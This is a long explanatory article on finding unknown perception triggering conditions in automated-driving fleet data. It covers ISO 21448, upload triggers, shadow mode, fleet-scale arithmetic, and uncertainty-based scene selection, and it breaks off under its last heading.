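# Finding Unknown Perception Triggering Conditions in Vehicle Fleet and Field Data

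## What is an unknown triggering condition, and why look for it in field data?

A triggering condition is a condition in a driving scene that sets off hazardous behaviour in a car whose parts all work as designed. For example, when the sun is low behind a white trailer, a car can drive towards the trailer because its software does not detect it in the glare, even though the camera is intact and the software has no bugs. Engineers who develop driver assistance and automated driving list many such conditions before a car goes on sale, but they miss some. Field data, meaning recordings and reports from test fleets and customers' cars on public roads, are one of the few places where developers can find the ones they missed.

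The vocabulary comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard first published in preliminary form in 2019. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken components and software faults. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured the safety of a system that drives in motorway traffic jams, uses potholes to illustrate the boundary between the two standards. If nobody specified that the car must slow down for a bad road surface, hitting a pothole at full speed does not count as a malfunction under ISO 26262.

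### What perception does

Perception is the part of the driving software that turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surrounding objects, lanes and free space. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, divide perception into a sensing part and an algorithm part. On their test robot, the sensing part merges the laser returns from four lidars, one at each corner, and filters out the ground. The algorithm part then fills an occupancy grid, a map of the area around the robot that records which cells hold something. Another component finds the nearest occupied cell and applies the emergency brake if that cell is too close.

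All later processing uses the grid, so an obstacle that never enters the grid has no effect on braking. ISO describes a vehicle's perceived scene as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth", where ground truth is what is really there.

### One invented case, from glare to collision

A car travels along a motorway at 90 km/h while an assistance system controls its speed and steering. Ahead, a white trailer is stopped at the end of a queue, with the low sun directly behind it.

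The scene feature is the pale trailer against the backlight, which leaves almost no contrast in the camera image. The functional insufficiency is in the object detector, which detects backlit pale trailers poorly because its training images held few of them. This weakness was present from the first day but had no effect until this scene activated it. The wrong output, which ISO calls an "output insufficiency", is a list of objects without the trailer. Engineers call such a miss a false negative, and a reaction to an object that does not exist a false positive. Suppose too that the radar did return an echo from the trailer, but the fusion software discarded it, as it does echoes from bridges and signs. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiencies" for weaknesses that cause hazardous behaviour only in combination. The hazardous behaviour appears at the level of the whole car,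 which does not brake. Harm follows if the car hits the trailer.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, add time to this chain. One missed camera frame is harmless because the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards, but it cannot compensate for a persistent miss. Suppose the trailer comes within camera range at 100 metres, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the figure Werling and colleagues use in a worked example. The car needs about 57 metres to stop. If the detector misses the trailer for one second, 75 metres remain and the car stops in time. If it misses the trailer for two seconds, 50 metres remain and the car hits it at about 36 km/h.

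Czarnecki and Kuwajima also sort scene conditions by what they affect. The trailer's presence in the lane affects both the camera image and the chance of harm. Its colour affects only the image, and road grip affects only the chance of harm. If the trailer were parked on the hard shoulder, the same glare would therefore cause the same miss but no crash. Recordings should contain far more misses than collisions, which is a large part of the reason to search them.

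Whether a person stands between the missing brake and the collision depends on the level of driving automation. ISO takes over the six levels that the engineering society SAE defined:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback if the system cannot cope | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
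| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who stays ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which the developer designed the system. For BMW's Level 3 system, it is motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues argue that up to Level 2, engineers can cap the steering and braking forces so that an attentive driver can correct most of what goes wrong. From Level 3 on, where the system is called an "automated driving system", that safeguard largely disappears and safety depends much more on perception.

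### The four scenario areas

ISO classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the four classes as follows: Area 1 is known and not hazardous, Area 2 is known and hazardous, Area 3 is unknown and hazardous, and Area 4 is unknown and not hazardous. The backlit trailer is in Area 3 until somebody notices the miss. Identifying the hazard moves it to Area 2, and mitigating it, for example with a retrained detector, moves it to Area 1. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the 2019 version of the process in these two steps. Area 4 scenarios are harmless but still take effort, because nobody can tell them from Area 3 scenarios without examining them.

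Developers cannot find everything in Area 3 by analysis alone, because analysis starts from what people can write down. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues built a database of potential triggering conditions from published taxonomies, dividing broad categories such as weather into rain, snow and fog, and then into light, medium and heavy. They added one condition at a time to a simple road scene and asked experts and developers how it would affect each part of the robot. This orderly method found plausible problems. For example, heavy fog could show up as phantom objects. But the method cannot find conditions missing from the taxonomies, and it leaves combinations for later. A list of 100 conditions yields 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

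Simulation goes further by finding failures that nobody had predicted. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates scene layouts, runs them in a simulator and flags an Area 3 scenario whenever the navigation software violates a safety boundary. But the search varies only what the layouts encode, and, as Expósito Jiménez and colleagues note, realistic sensor models are very hard to build. A simulator therefore tends to leave out conditions such as glare on a dirty windscreen until somebody thinks to add them.

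Test driving before release does expose the system to real-world conditions, but only for a limited number of hours. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in 10,000 test hours. A fleet of 100,000 customer cars, each driven an hour a day, would encounter it about once a day.

Engineers can reduce the test data they need by estimating each sensor's failure rate separately and combining the results. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with three different sensors that brakes when at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 pedestrian encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two times respectively. If the misses are independent, the estimated chance that the car as a whole fails is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the car as a single black box would take about a hundred times as much data to support the same figure. The calculation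 assumes independence as a first step, but heavy road spray that degrades camera and lidar together would violate that assumption. Their framework also analyses dependent failures, though engineers can only model a dependence that they suspect or that their data already contain.

Statistical testing also serves a different purpose from a search for triggering conditions, since it checks how often a system fails, not which conditions cause the failures. In ISO's worked example, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often, per distance driven, than human drivers have rear-end collisions on average. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed proposals for shortening the road tests that such a benchmark requires and concluded that none could fully replace those tests. Even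 a system that passes may have many unidentified triggering conditions, if each is rare enough. Estimating how many remain is a hard problem in its own right.

### Three kinds of unknown

"Unknown" covers three situations, and they call for different searches.

A triggering condition may be one that nobody has listed. UL, a certification company, gives the example of an animal whose class is missing from the training data. The detector has no category for the animal, and probably no engineer wrote a test for it. Any search that starts with a query for a named thing will miss it.

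A condition may also be on the list without anyone knowing that it causes failure. ISO calls this a "potential triggering condition". It becomes a triggering condition once someone establishes that it can initiate the hazardous reaction. For example, low sun might be listed in the database for years with a note that the detector handles it. In this case the developer already has the label and needs evidence, such as a comparison of error counts in low-sun clips and other clips.

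The last situation is a combination of conditions. The detector passes separate tests with low sun and with white trailers but fails when the two coincide. The invented trailer example belongs here, and many real cases probably do too, because even a modest list of conditions produces many pairs and triples. ISO's definition allows for several conditions that build up gradually, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima define a triggering condition as the combination of the missed object and whatever else in the scene contributed to the miss.

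All three depend on the developer and the date. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life, and a condition that one company has already fixed may be in another's Area 3.

### What ISO requires after release

The 2019 version had no clause on the period after customers start using a function. In 2022, ISO added clause 13, "Operation phase activities", with headings for topics for observation and for a process to evaluate and resolve issues. Betschinske and colleagues summarise the duty as defining a field monitoring process, which may include checking whether the residual risk estimate at release was accurate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that the monitoring findings go back into the development process.

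Werling and colleagues give three reasons for a manufacturer to monitor its fleet: developers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and the mix of scenarios may shift over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In their example, a dedicated team works around the clock on every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet, in which a car that cannot continue its trip brings itself to a safe state. If these manoeuvres cluster on a stretch of road, BMW can shut the function down there. The paper reports that the fleet is operating within expected norms, but this is the manufacturer's own account and comes without figures. A car starts such a manoeuvre after something on board has registered a problem, so this monitoring would miss a trailer that the software never detected.

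None of this had fundamentally changed by late 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a revised edition, *ISO/AWI 21448*, with a project start date of 14 October 2025. ISO was still studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The project's scope text is identical to that of the 2022 edition, which remains in force.

Two newer documents add duties related to clause 13. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI components in road vehicles published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024), requires developers to monitor an AI system in operation and define processes for keeping it safe, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). It tailors and extends ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues object that, like ISO 21448, it relies on someone having already broken the acceptable risk for the whole car down into error rates for the AI component. ISO/TS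 5083, a 2025 specification for automated driving systems, includes a post-deployment phase with operational monitoring and field updates, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

### The missing error signal

A duty to monitor does not specify what to look for. When the detector misses the trailer, it outputs an empty lane, which can look exactly like its output for a lane that really is empty. No fault code appears, because nothing is faulty. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor that checks an AI component against formal specifications while it runs and logs each violation for later use. This helps with failures that somebody could specify in advance, such as an object vanishing between frames, but much less with a trailer that never appeared in the output.

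A simulator records the true position of every object, so a program can find each one the perception system missed, but the scenes contain only what the builders put in. Field data does include unforeseen scenes, but it comes without the true positions. Every method for finding perception failures in field data therefore needs some sign of error from outside the output being checked, such as a driver who brakes, a second sensor that disagrees, or a larger model that processes the recording afterwards.

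Such signs are imperfect, and engineers measure their accuracy with two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged clips that show real failures. Recall is the share of real failures that the search flags. Suppose a month of recordings holds 1,000 perception failures, and a search flags 500 clips, of which 100 show one. Precision is 20 percent and recall is 10 percent. Engineers can calculate precision by watching the 500 clips. To calculate recall, they would also have to know about the other 900 failures, which are in recordings nobody has watched.

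## How does a vehicle decide what to record and send back?

A search for missed objects can cover only the data that cars record and send back, which is a small fraction of what their sensors produce. *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2025) puts the output of a car with a full set of automated-driving sensors at up to 2.5 gigabytes per second, or 9 terabytes per hour. Uploading an hour of this data would take about 42 days on a home connection, assuming an ordinary upload speed of 20 megabits per second.

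Customer cars have fewer sensors and compress their video. Suppose one produces a hundredth as much data, 25 megabytes per second. An hour of driving then takes ten hours to upload. A million such cars, each driven an hour a day, would produce 90 petabytes daily. At an assumed storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping one day's recordings would cost $1.8 million a month before labelling, and most would show ordinary traffic. Developers therefore have the car select what to save while it drives. The car soon overwrites the rest, so the choice is final.

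### From the ring buffer to the reviewer

The car writes its sensor data into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data replace the oldest. At 25 megabytes per second, a 30-second buffer takes up 750 megabytes. The buffer is necessary because a perception failure happens before the event that reveals it. When a driver brakes for a backlit trailer, engineers need the data from the preceding seconds, when the detector missed it. They also need the detector's output, or at least the software version, so that they can rerun the same software on the clip.

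An upload trigger is a rule or small model on the vehicle that decides which recordings to keep and send. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) builds upload triggers from yes-or-no tests on the scene and the vehicle's signals, such as whether the camera image shows more than five cars. The software combines the tests logically and evaluates them at a set rate, for example twice a second. When any upload trigger fires, the car saves its cached data and records which ones fired. The cache holds only the latest value of each signal, so a search for missed objects would need a cache that covers a longer period.

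*System and method for obtaining training data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes a different way to build upload triggers. It is a European patent granted to Tesla on a 2019 application, and the design it describes may differ from what Tesla deployed. The triggers are small classifiers that read the intermediate results of the neural network already running in the car, so they need little extra computation. Each classifier scores the scene, and the car keeps the data if the score exceeds a threshold and the scene meets further conditions, such as time of day or location. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 at a time.

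One of the patent's example conditions limits collection to once every 30 minutes to avoid near-duplicates. But if an upload trigger would otherwise fire at random every 20 minutes on average, the limit blocks it 60 percent of the time, and any real failure during that time is lost. The limit hardly matters for a trigger that fires every few weeks.

The car then compresses the clip. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, note that compression, unlike selection, can change how accurate the data are. This matters especially for low-contrast failures, because video compression saves space partly by dropping faint detail. The edge of a pale trailer against a bright sky may be among the first details lost, and engineers who replay the clip would then be testing the detector on a different image from the one it processed in the car.

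Compressed clips wait in a queue for a connection, which is Wi-Fi or cellular in the Tesla patent. If the connection can't carry all the clips, the order in which they are sent determines which ones arrive. *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data* (Niu and Gaikaiwari, 2025), a patent assigned to the robotaxi developer GM Cruise, claims a system in which a fleet computer sends cars prioritized upload triggers. The car transmits data according to these priorities, and if they pass a threshold, it stops driving to process the data. A robotaxi operator can take a car out of service for this, but a carmaker can't do so with a customer's car.

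In the Tesla patent, people quickly look through the returned images and discard those that do not show the requested object. Clips of unexplained behaviour take longer to sort. Su Qingtao, writing for the Chinese car site 42HOW, describes how engineers trace an unexpected emergency stop back through the software. The fault lies in perception if it reported an obstacle that was not there, and in prediction if perception was right but the software wrongly predicted that a neighbouring vehicle would cut in. Su calls this process manual and costly.

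### What makes an upload trigger fire

Some upload triggers respond to the driver's actions, such as hard braking, swerving, or switching off the assistance system. They need only signals that the car already measures, and they can catch conditions that nobody has listed because they aren't tied to a particular object. But they also fire for reasons unrelated to perception, such as a driver nearly missing an exit, and they don't fire when a miss had no consequences, as with the trailer on the hard shoulder.

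An upload trigger that fires when sensors disagree catches some of those harmless misses. Su, drawing on a talk that Tesla gave in 2021, gives the example of a radar detecting a target that the camera misses. In the trailer case, the trigger would have to compare the camera's detections with the radar echoes before the fusion software discards those echoes. It would then also fire for many bridges and signs whose echoes the software was right to discard. If heavy spray blinds both sensors, neither detects the target and the trigger does not fire.

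Other upload triggers look for objects that flicker or vanish. A real trailer does not disappear for half a second, so a detection that comes and goes suggests an error, whatever the cause. Su mentions upload triggers that fire when the box drawn around an object shakes by more than a set amount. Some companies also compare the raw detections with the output of the tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame and fills short gaps. A large difference between the two shows that the tracker has hidden a detection error. This check can catch errors that a comparison with the driver would miss, because the vehicle can drive normally on the smoothed result. But it needs at least one detection, so it cannot find a trailer that the detector never picked up.

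A car can also run two software versions side by side and save the scenes where their outputs differ. If one version reports a trailer and the other an empty lane, at least one is wrong, and a larger model or a person can determine which. But two versions trained on mostly the same images probably share many weaknesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The second version also needs computing power. Su writes that the Mobileye chip common in Level 2 cars at the time did not let carmakers run their own software, so they would have needed an extra chip, which they would probably have installed in only a few vehicles.

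Finally, developers can ask the fleet for one kind of scene. In Karpathy's design, engineers train a classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of, say, a tyre on the road, and send it to the cars over the air without updating the driving software. According to the patent, a classifier for cobblestones could start gathering images within minutes. This method suits a condition that is already on the list but whose effect is unknown. If the fleet returns thousands of clips selected for low sun rather than for errors, the developer can compare their miss rate with that of other clips.

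Because the classifier reads the driving network's intermediate results, it may miss the same things the network does. If the network barely responds to a pale trailer against glare, the classifier may too, in which case the car won't send the images the request was meant to collect. The patent partly addresses this. Once enough cars have reported something at one place, the server can tell every car nearby to send images regardless of its classifier's score. This works for a tyre that stays on a slip road, but not for glare that depends on the sun's position.

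Reis and colleagues try to let engineers make targeted requests without programming. An engineer types a request in plain language, such as a request for pedestrians in snow, and a large language model translates it into the yes-or-no tests described above, following a fixed grammar. They tried 14 requests on 35 hand-labelled images. The resulting upload triggers had a recall of 0.66, against 0.76 when the model wrote unrestricted code and 0.75 when a vision-language model judged each image directly. The fixed grammar ran fastest, and translating the same request twice gave nearly identical results (a similarity of 0.97, against 0.39 for unrestricted code). The recall figures are rough because they come from only 35 images. Reis and colleagues also note that the framework does not correct errors made by the ready-made detectors its tests rely on.

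Developers can use a detector's own uncertainty as an upload trigger as well.

### What shadow mode compares

Shadow mode means running driving software on a vehicle without letting it control anything, so that developers can compare its output with what the driver did. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a mode in which the sensors and computers run but the connections to the steering, brakes and accelerator are electronically cut. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) classes shadow mode as a form of virtual testing that uses the real environment and the human driver's decisions as the reference.

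Developers can compare braking, planned paths or detections. For example, a car approaches the stopped trailer at 90 km/h with the software in shadow mode. The software requests no braking, while the driver brakes at 7 m/s². The software's planned path covers 75 metres in the next three seconds, but the car travels only 43.5 metres. The software's list of detected objects does not include the trailer. Drivers produce no object lists, so the reference for detections has to come from another source, such as a different software version.

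The braking and path comparisons show that something differed but not which part of the software was responsible. Su adds that the comparisons can point to the wrong part, for example when an error in the control software looks like a bad decision. Su therefore considers much of what shadow mode returns invalid, and argues that it will become truly valuable only once developers have largely solved perception. That seems too strong when the goal is to find triggering conditions, because a clip in which a perception failure gave the planner wrong input is exactly what is needed, even though it doesn't help someone improve the planner.

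The driver is also an imperfect reference, because drivers make mistakes and two good drivers may handle the same scene differently. Wang Haowei, an engineer quoted by Su, suggests treating a large difference between the driver's actions and the software's as a sign that the driver may be at fault and should be warned, and a small one as a sign that the software needs to learn. The rule makes sense for his example of a driver who stamps on the accelerator instead of the brake. In the trailer case, however, it would fault the driver for braking hard in what the software took to be an empty lane.

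A more basic limit is that the car never carries out the software's choices. Suppose the software would have moved into the left lane to pass the queue. The actual car stayed in its lane, so the drivers on the left never had to brake or decide whether to make room. Even a longer recording would not show what they would have done. Engineers can continue from that point in a simulator, but a model then generates the other drivers' reactions. Su says only a few companies could simulate with real recorded roads at all.

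Errors cannot build up in shadow mode either. If the software were steering at 90 km/h, a heading error of one degree would move the car sideways by about 0.9 metres in two seconds. In shadow mode, a person keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software starts from there with every frame.

This problem affects perception less than planning, because the camera image depends on the scene and the car's position, whoever is driving. But the driver controls that position. If the driver starts braking 150 metres from the trailer, the car approaches slowly, and the recording cannot show whether the detector would have found the trailer in time at full speed. Shadow mode can establish that the detector missed an object in the images it received, but engineers can only estimate how long the miss would have lasted with the software in control.

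### What Tesla reported, and what others found

Tesla made shadow mode well known, partly through its letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which oversees automated vehicle testing in the state. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, published long extracts from the letter on the 2017 reporting year in February 2018. Tesla said that it had not tested any vehicles on California's public roads in autonomous mode, as state law defines it, and so had no disengagements (deactivations of autonomous mode during testing) to report. It said that "hundreds of thousands of customer-owned vehicles" ran features in the background without operating the controls. Tesla said that it compared those features with its existing Autopilot assistance system and with how people drove, and that it analysed data from billions of miles, sent over the air. In a later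 letter, quoted by the car news site Electrek, Tesla again said that it relied heavily on "fleet learning".

The billions of miles cannot mean billions of miles of video, because one billion miles would come to 3 exabytes at the 25 megabytes per second assumed earlier and an average of 30 mph. Most of the data were presumably much smaller, such as trip statistics and short clips. The printed extracts do not give the volume of data, the number of clips or the number of errors found. They show that Tesla described such a programme to its regulator, but not how well it worked.

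Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. In 2017, Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* reported that an owner had examined his car's software and found that its network could recognise construction zones. Several other owners had noticed their cars uploading more data than before. These were anecdotes, without measured upload volumes.

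In 2021, the Netherlands Forensic Institute decrypted driving data stored in Tesla cars. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch forensic lab says it has decoded Tesla's driving data* (2021), the institute found records of speed, accelerator position, steering angle, braking and Autopilot use, in some cases going back more than a year. These findings are evidence of what the cars store, but they don't establish what the cars upload.

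The best evidence of an actual upload comes from a lawsuit over a crash on 25 April 2019. Tesla said it could not find the crash data. The Spokesman-Review reported in August 2025, from court documents, that the car had sent the data automatically right after the crash and that Tesla's servers had confirmed receipt. According to the Washington Post, quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), the plaintiffs proved this by hiring a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a copy of the Autopilot unit's memory and within minutes found the data, marked for deletion, and the confirmation.

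However, a collision is the easiest event for a car to detect. None of these examinations measured how much ordinary driving Tesla's cars upload or how often a disagreement in shadow mode leads to an upload.

### The arithmetic of a rare condition

Suppose a triggering condition occurs once per million miles, and an upload trigger catches 80 percent of the cases but also fires falsely once per 1,000 miles. Each day, a million cars driving 30 miles each cover 30 million miles and meet the condition 30 times. The developer receives 24 clips that show the condition and 30,000 false ones, a precision of 0.08 percent.

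This is no burden for a single car, which sends a false clip about once a month and would meet the condition itself about once in 91 years. Across the fleet, however, triage at one minute per clip would take reviewers 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 people.

The developer can reduce the number of clips people review by raising the threshold on the car or by having a larger model on the server filter the clips first. The figures in the last two rows are assumptions chosen to illustrate the trade-off.

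| Setup | Real clips per day | False clips per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, one false clip per 1,000 miles | 24 | 30,000 | 0.08% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 40%, one false clip per 100,000 miles | 12 | 300 | 3.8% |
| Original threshold, then a server model that keeps 90% of real clips and 1% of false ones | 22 | 300 | 6.7% |

The server model does better here because it receives the clips that a stricter threshold would have left on the car. The fleet still uploads all 30,000 false clips, which at 750 megabytes each is 22.5 terabytes a day, or 0.025% of the 90 petabytes the fleet records.

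The calculation assumes that somebody knows what a real clip looks like. If nobody has named the condition, the 24 clips arrive unlabelled among the 30,000, and the developer has no indication that they belong together. The 80 percent recall is even harder to check than recall in stored recordings, because the six cases that the upload trigger misses each day are gone from the ring buffer within seconds.

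### Closing the loop

All the upload triggers described so far judge each scene by itself, so they would save the ten-thousandth clip of a snowy junction as well as the first. Reis and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on what they call Fast Data, argue that a clip's value depends on what the developer already has, and propose that the car take this into account as it drives. In their feedback loop, the developer specifies a target, such as an even spread over some feature of the scene. The car keeps a compact running estimate of the current spread, scores each new scene by how much it would close the gap to the target, keeps or discards it, and updates the estimate. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but cites the group's November 2025 feedback-control paper for an implementation.

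That implementation models the data as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution described by its mean and spread, and updates both with every new image. The distance *d* of an image from the mean, measured relative to the spread (the Mahalanobis distance), then determines the chance that the car keeps it:

*P*(keep) = 1 − *κ* · exp(−*d*²/2)

The factor *κ* rises from 0 to 1 during a warm-up period, so the car keeps nearly every image at first. After the warm-up, it keeps no images exactly at the mean, about 39 percent of those at distance 1 from the mean, and about 86 percent of those at distance 2.

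Reis and colleagues tested this loop on 1,356 images from 20 minutes of driving by one research car, aiming to balance the number of vehicles per image. The loop kept 817 images, about 40 percent fewer, and the coefficient of variation, a measure of unevenness, fell 25.9 percent, from 0.73 to 0.541. It mostly removed the common images with 8 to 11 vehicles. Images with more than 17 vehicles remained scarce because a selection rule can only keep scenes the car encountered.

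The choice of feature is a weakness for finding perception failures. The vehicle counts came from an object detector, so if the detector missed a trailer, the system would record a slightly emptier road and might discard the image as a common one. The running estimate also includes the images that the car discards, so it tracks what the car has driven past rather than what it has stored. The experiment measured balance but did not test whether a detector trained on the 817 images makes fewer mistakes than one trained on all 1,356.

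A second version of the rule shows how balancing a dataset can conflict with finding unknown conditions. The farther an image is from the mean, the more likely this version is to keep it, up to a fixed boundary beyond which it discards everything. On 6,000 artificial data points, it came closest to an even spread and kept only 877 of them, compared with 3,353 for the formula above. But the points beyond the boundary are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the rest of the data, and could well include scenes that nobody anticipated. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that these points may be valuable.

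## Can a model's own uncertainty point to scenes it has never seen?

Vehicle count, which the feedback loop uses to balance a dataset, has little to do with whether the detector copes with a scene. A perception model's class probabilities, and the internal features from which it computes them, are more directly related to this. If these numbers differ for scenes unlike the training data, a car or a server can use them to search for conditions that nobody has listed. Reis and colleagues group scores based on these numbers with the upload triggers that compare a scene with data the developer already has.

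### Noise and missing training data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. A grainy patch 80 metres ahead at night may be a cyclist or a signpost, and further training would not help because the image lacks the detail to tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. A detector may be uncertain about a sharp daylight image of an overturned caravan because its training set had none, and a few hundred labelled examples could fix that.

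To find scenes that were missing from the model's training data, a developer needs the epistemic part of its uncertainty. The aleatoric part still matters for safety, because road spray that makes every image ambiguous is also a triggering condition. But more images of spray will not help much, so the developer has to add another sensor or narrow the operational design domain.

The simplest measure, predictive entropy, mixes the two. For class probabilities *p*ₖ it is

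*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

With two classes, entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one of them and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at fifty-fifty. To separate the two parts, developers train an ensemble, meaning *M* networks of the same design with different random starting points. They then subtract the members' average entropy from the entropy of the average prediction *p̄*:

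*MI* = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*⁽ᵐ⁾)

This quantity, the mutual information, is large only when each network is fairly confident and their predictions disagree. Noise in the image should make all the networks uncertain, since they all process the same image. Where the training data do not determine the answer, each network can give a different one. The table shows the probabilities two networks assign to "trailer" and "empty lane".

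| Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Entropy is the same in the first two rows, but only the first row indicates missing knowledge. In the last row, both networks assign 99 percent probability to an empty lane. If a trailer is standing there, neither measure gives any warning, and networks that share a design and a training set can easily make the same mistake.

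### Distance from the training data

Class probabilities also hide how strongly the network responded at all. A network computes them from raw scores, and only the differences between those scores count. Raw scores of 10 and 8 give the same split, 88 to 12 percent, as raw scores of 2 and 0. The energy score keeps the overall level:

*E*(*x*) = −ln Σ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*))

Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is the raw score for class *k*. The energy is −10.1 in the first case and −2.1 in the second, and the higher value, −2.1, means weaker evidence for every known class. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) notes that several of the best methods of this kind also fine-tune the network on images of unrelated objects. Their results therefore depend partly on which objects the developers thought to include.

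Other methods skip the probabilities and measure how far a scene's features *z* lie from those of a known class, with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*:

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

This is the Mahalanobis distance again, now applied to what the network extracts from the image instead of a vehicle count. PixOOD, the method that de Martino and colleagues speed up, works on small image patches. For each patch and each of 19 classes, such as road, car or sky, it takes the classifier's score and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 stored examples. From this pair it computes a value *F*ₖ between 0 and 1 for how typical the patch is of class *k*. The anomaly score is

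*s* = 1 − maxₖ *F*ₖ

A patch therefore scores high only if no known class explains it.

### Choosing what to label

In active learning, people use a model's scores to choose which unlabelled images to label next. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes how NVIDIA did this at the scale of a test fleet. The detector outputs a map for each class, giving the probability at each position that an object of that class is centred there. The team computed entropy or mutual information at each position and took the maximum or the average as the image's score.

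They first compared scores on 847,000 images that already had labels. Six networks trained on a random 100,000 images scored the rest, and they added 200,000 images at a time to the training set. Choosing images by maximum mutual information gave a detection accuracy of 75.3 (weighted mean average precision, on a scale to 100), against 73.4 for random choice and 68.0 for the images with the lowest scores. A substitute that needs less compute than an ensemble, running one network several times with random parts switched off, reached 72.0, which was worse than random choice.

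The second experiment came closer to fleet data. The reference model had seen few people or bicycles at night, so the team used recording metadata to shortlist 2 million night images. An ensemble of eight networks picked 19,000 of them, about 1 percent, and human experts picked another 19,000. Adding the model's choice raised accuracy for bicycles by 5.9 percent and for people by 3.3 percent, against 1.4 and 0.7 for the experts' choice. (The paper's text gives 1.1 for people, but its table gives 0.74.)

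However, those test images came from both selections, so the ensemble itself had picked many of them as difficult. On the experts' images alone, the ensemble's advantage shrank to 3.2 against 2.3 for bicycles and 1.35 against 1.28 for people, and cars improved less with the ensemble's selection than with the experts'. The gain for bicycles looks real, but the headline factor of four mostly reflects the test set. For a search, it matters more that all the new models performed about as well as the reference model on the old test set, so a developer who relied on that set would have concluded that nothing had improved.

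Engineers also already suspected night scenes with people and bicycles before the experiment began, and they used the uncertainty score to find useful examples within those scenes. Finding a condition no one suspects is harder, and Haussmann and colleagues did not test that.

Later work has moved in two directions. One is to select frames on the car, as *FrameScope* (Zhu and Yoon, 2025) does. The car must score each frame without access to later ones. The score uses the frame's effect on the network's parameters and its difference from earlier data to estimate how much training on it would improve the model. The car sends only the best frames to a larger cloud model for labels and retrains its own model when idle. Zhu and Yoon report consistent gains over other selection methods when the place, weather or time of day changes. But because the labels come from another model, any object that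 both models miss is treated as empty road in the training set.

Clips can instead be chosen by measured benefit. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues at NVIDIA and New York University (2026) split a pool of 31,539 ten-second clips by city. They used small trial runs to estimate how quickly clips from each city improve the model, then repeatedly added the clip with the largest expected gain. With 4,000 added clips, their method scored 84.3 on a combined measure of nine driving rules, compared with 80.4 for random choice. Choosing by entropy scored 73.5, barely above the starting model's 72.0.

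This result does not overturn the 2020 one, because it comes from a planner, which chooses a path, and the score was the entropy of a single network. Entropy is high wherever several paths are equally good, as at a wide junction, and such clips may teach the planner little. On a pool that people had already curated, entropy trailed random choice by less than one point. Still, the result is a reason not to upload clips just because they have the highest entropy. Retraining on the chosen clips would also change which ones score highest next time.

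Developers can also look for gaps in a dataset with models that combine images and text. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes *AIDE*, which uses such a model to identify what a dataset lacks, retrains the detector and checks whether retraining worked. AIDE runs on central servers, so it can search only the recordings that the cars' triggers selected for upload.

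### How well do the scores find unexpected objects?

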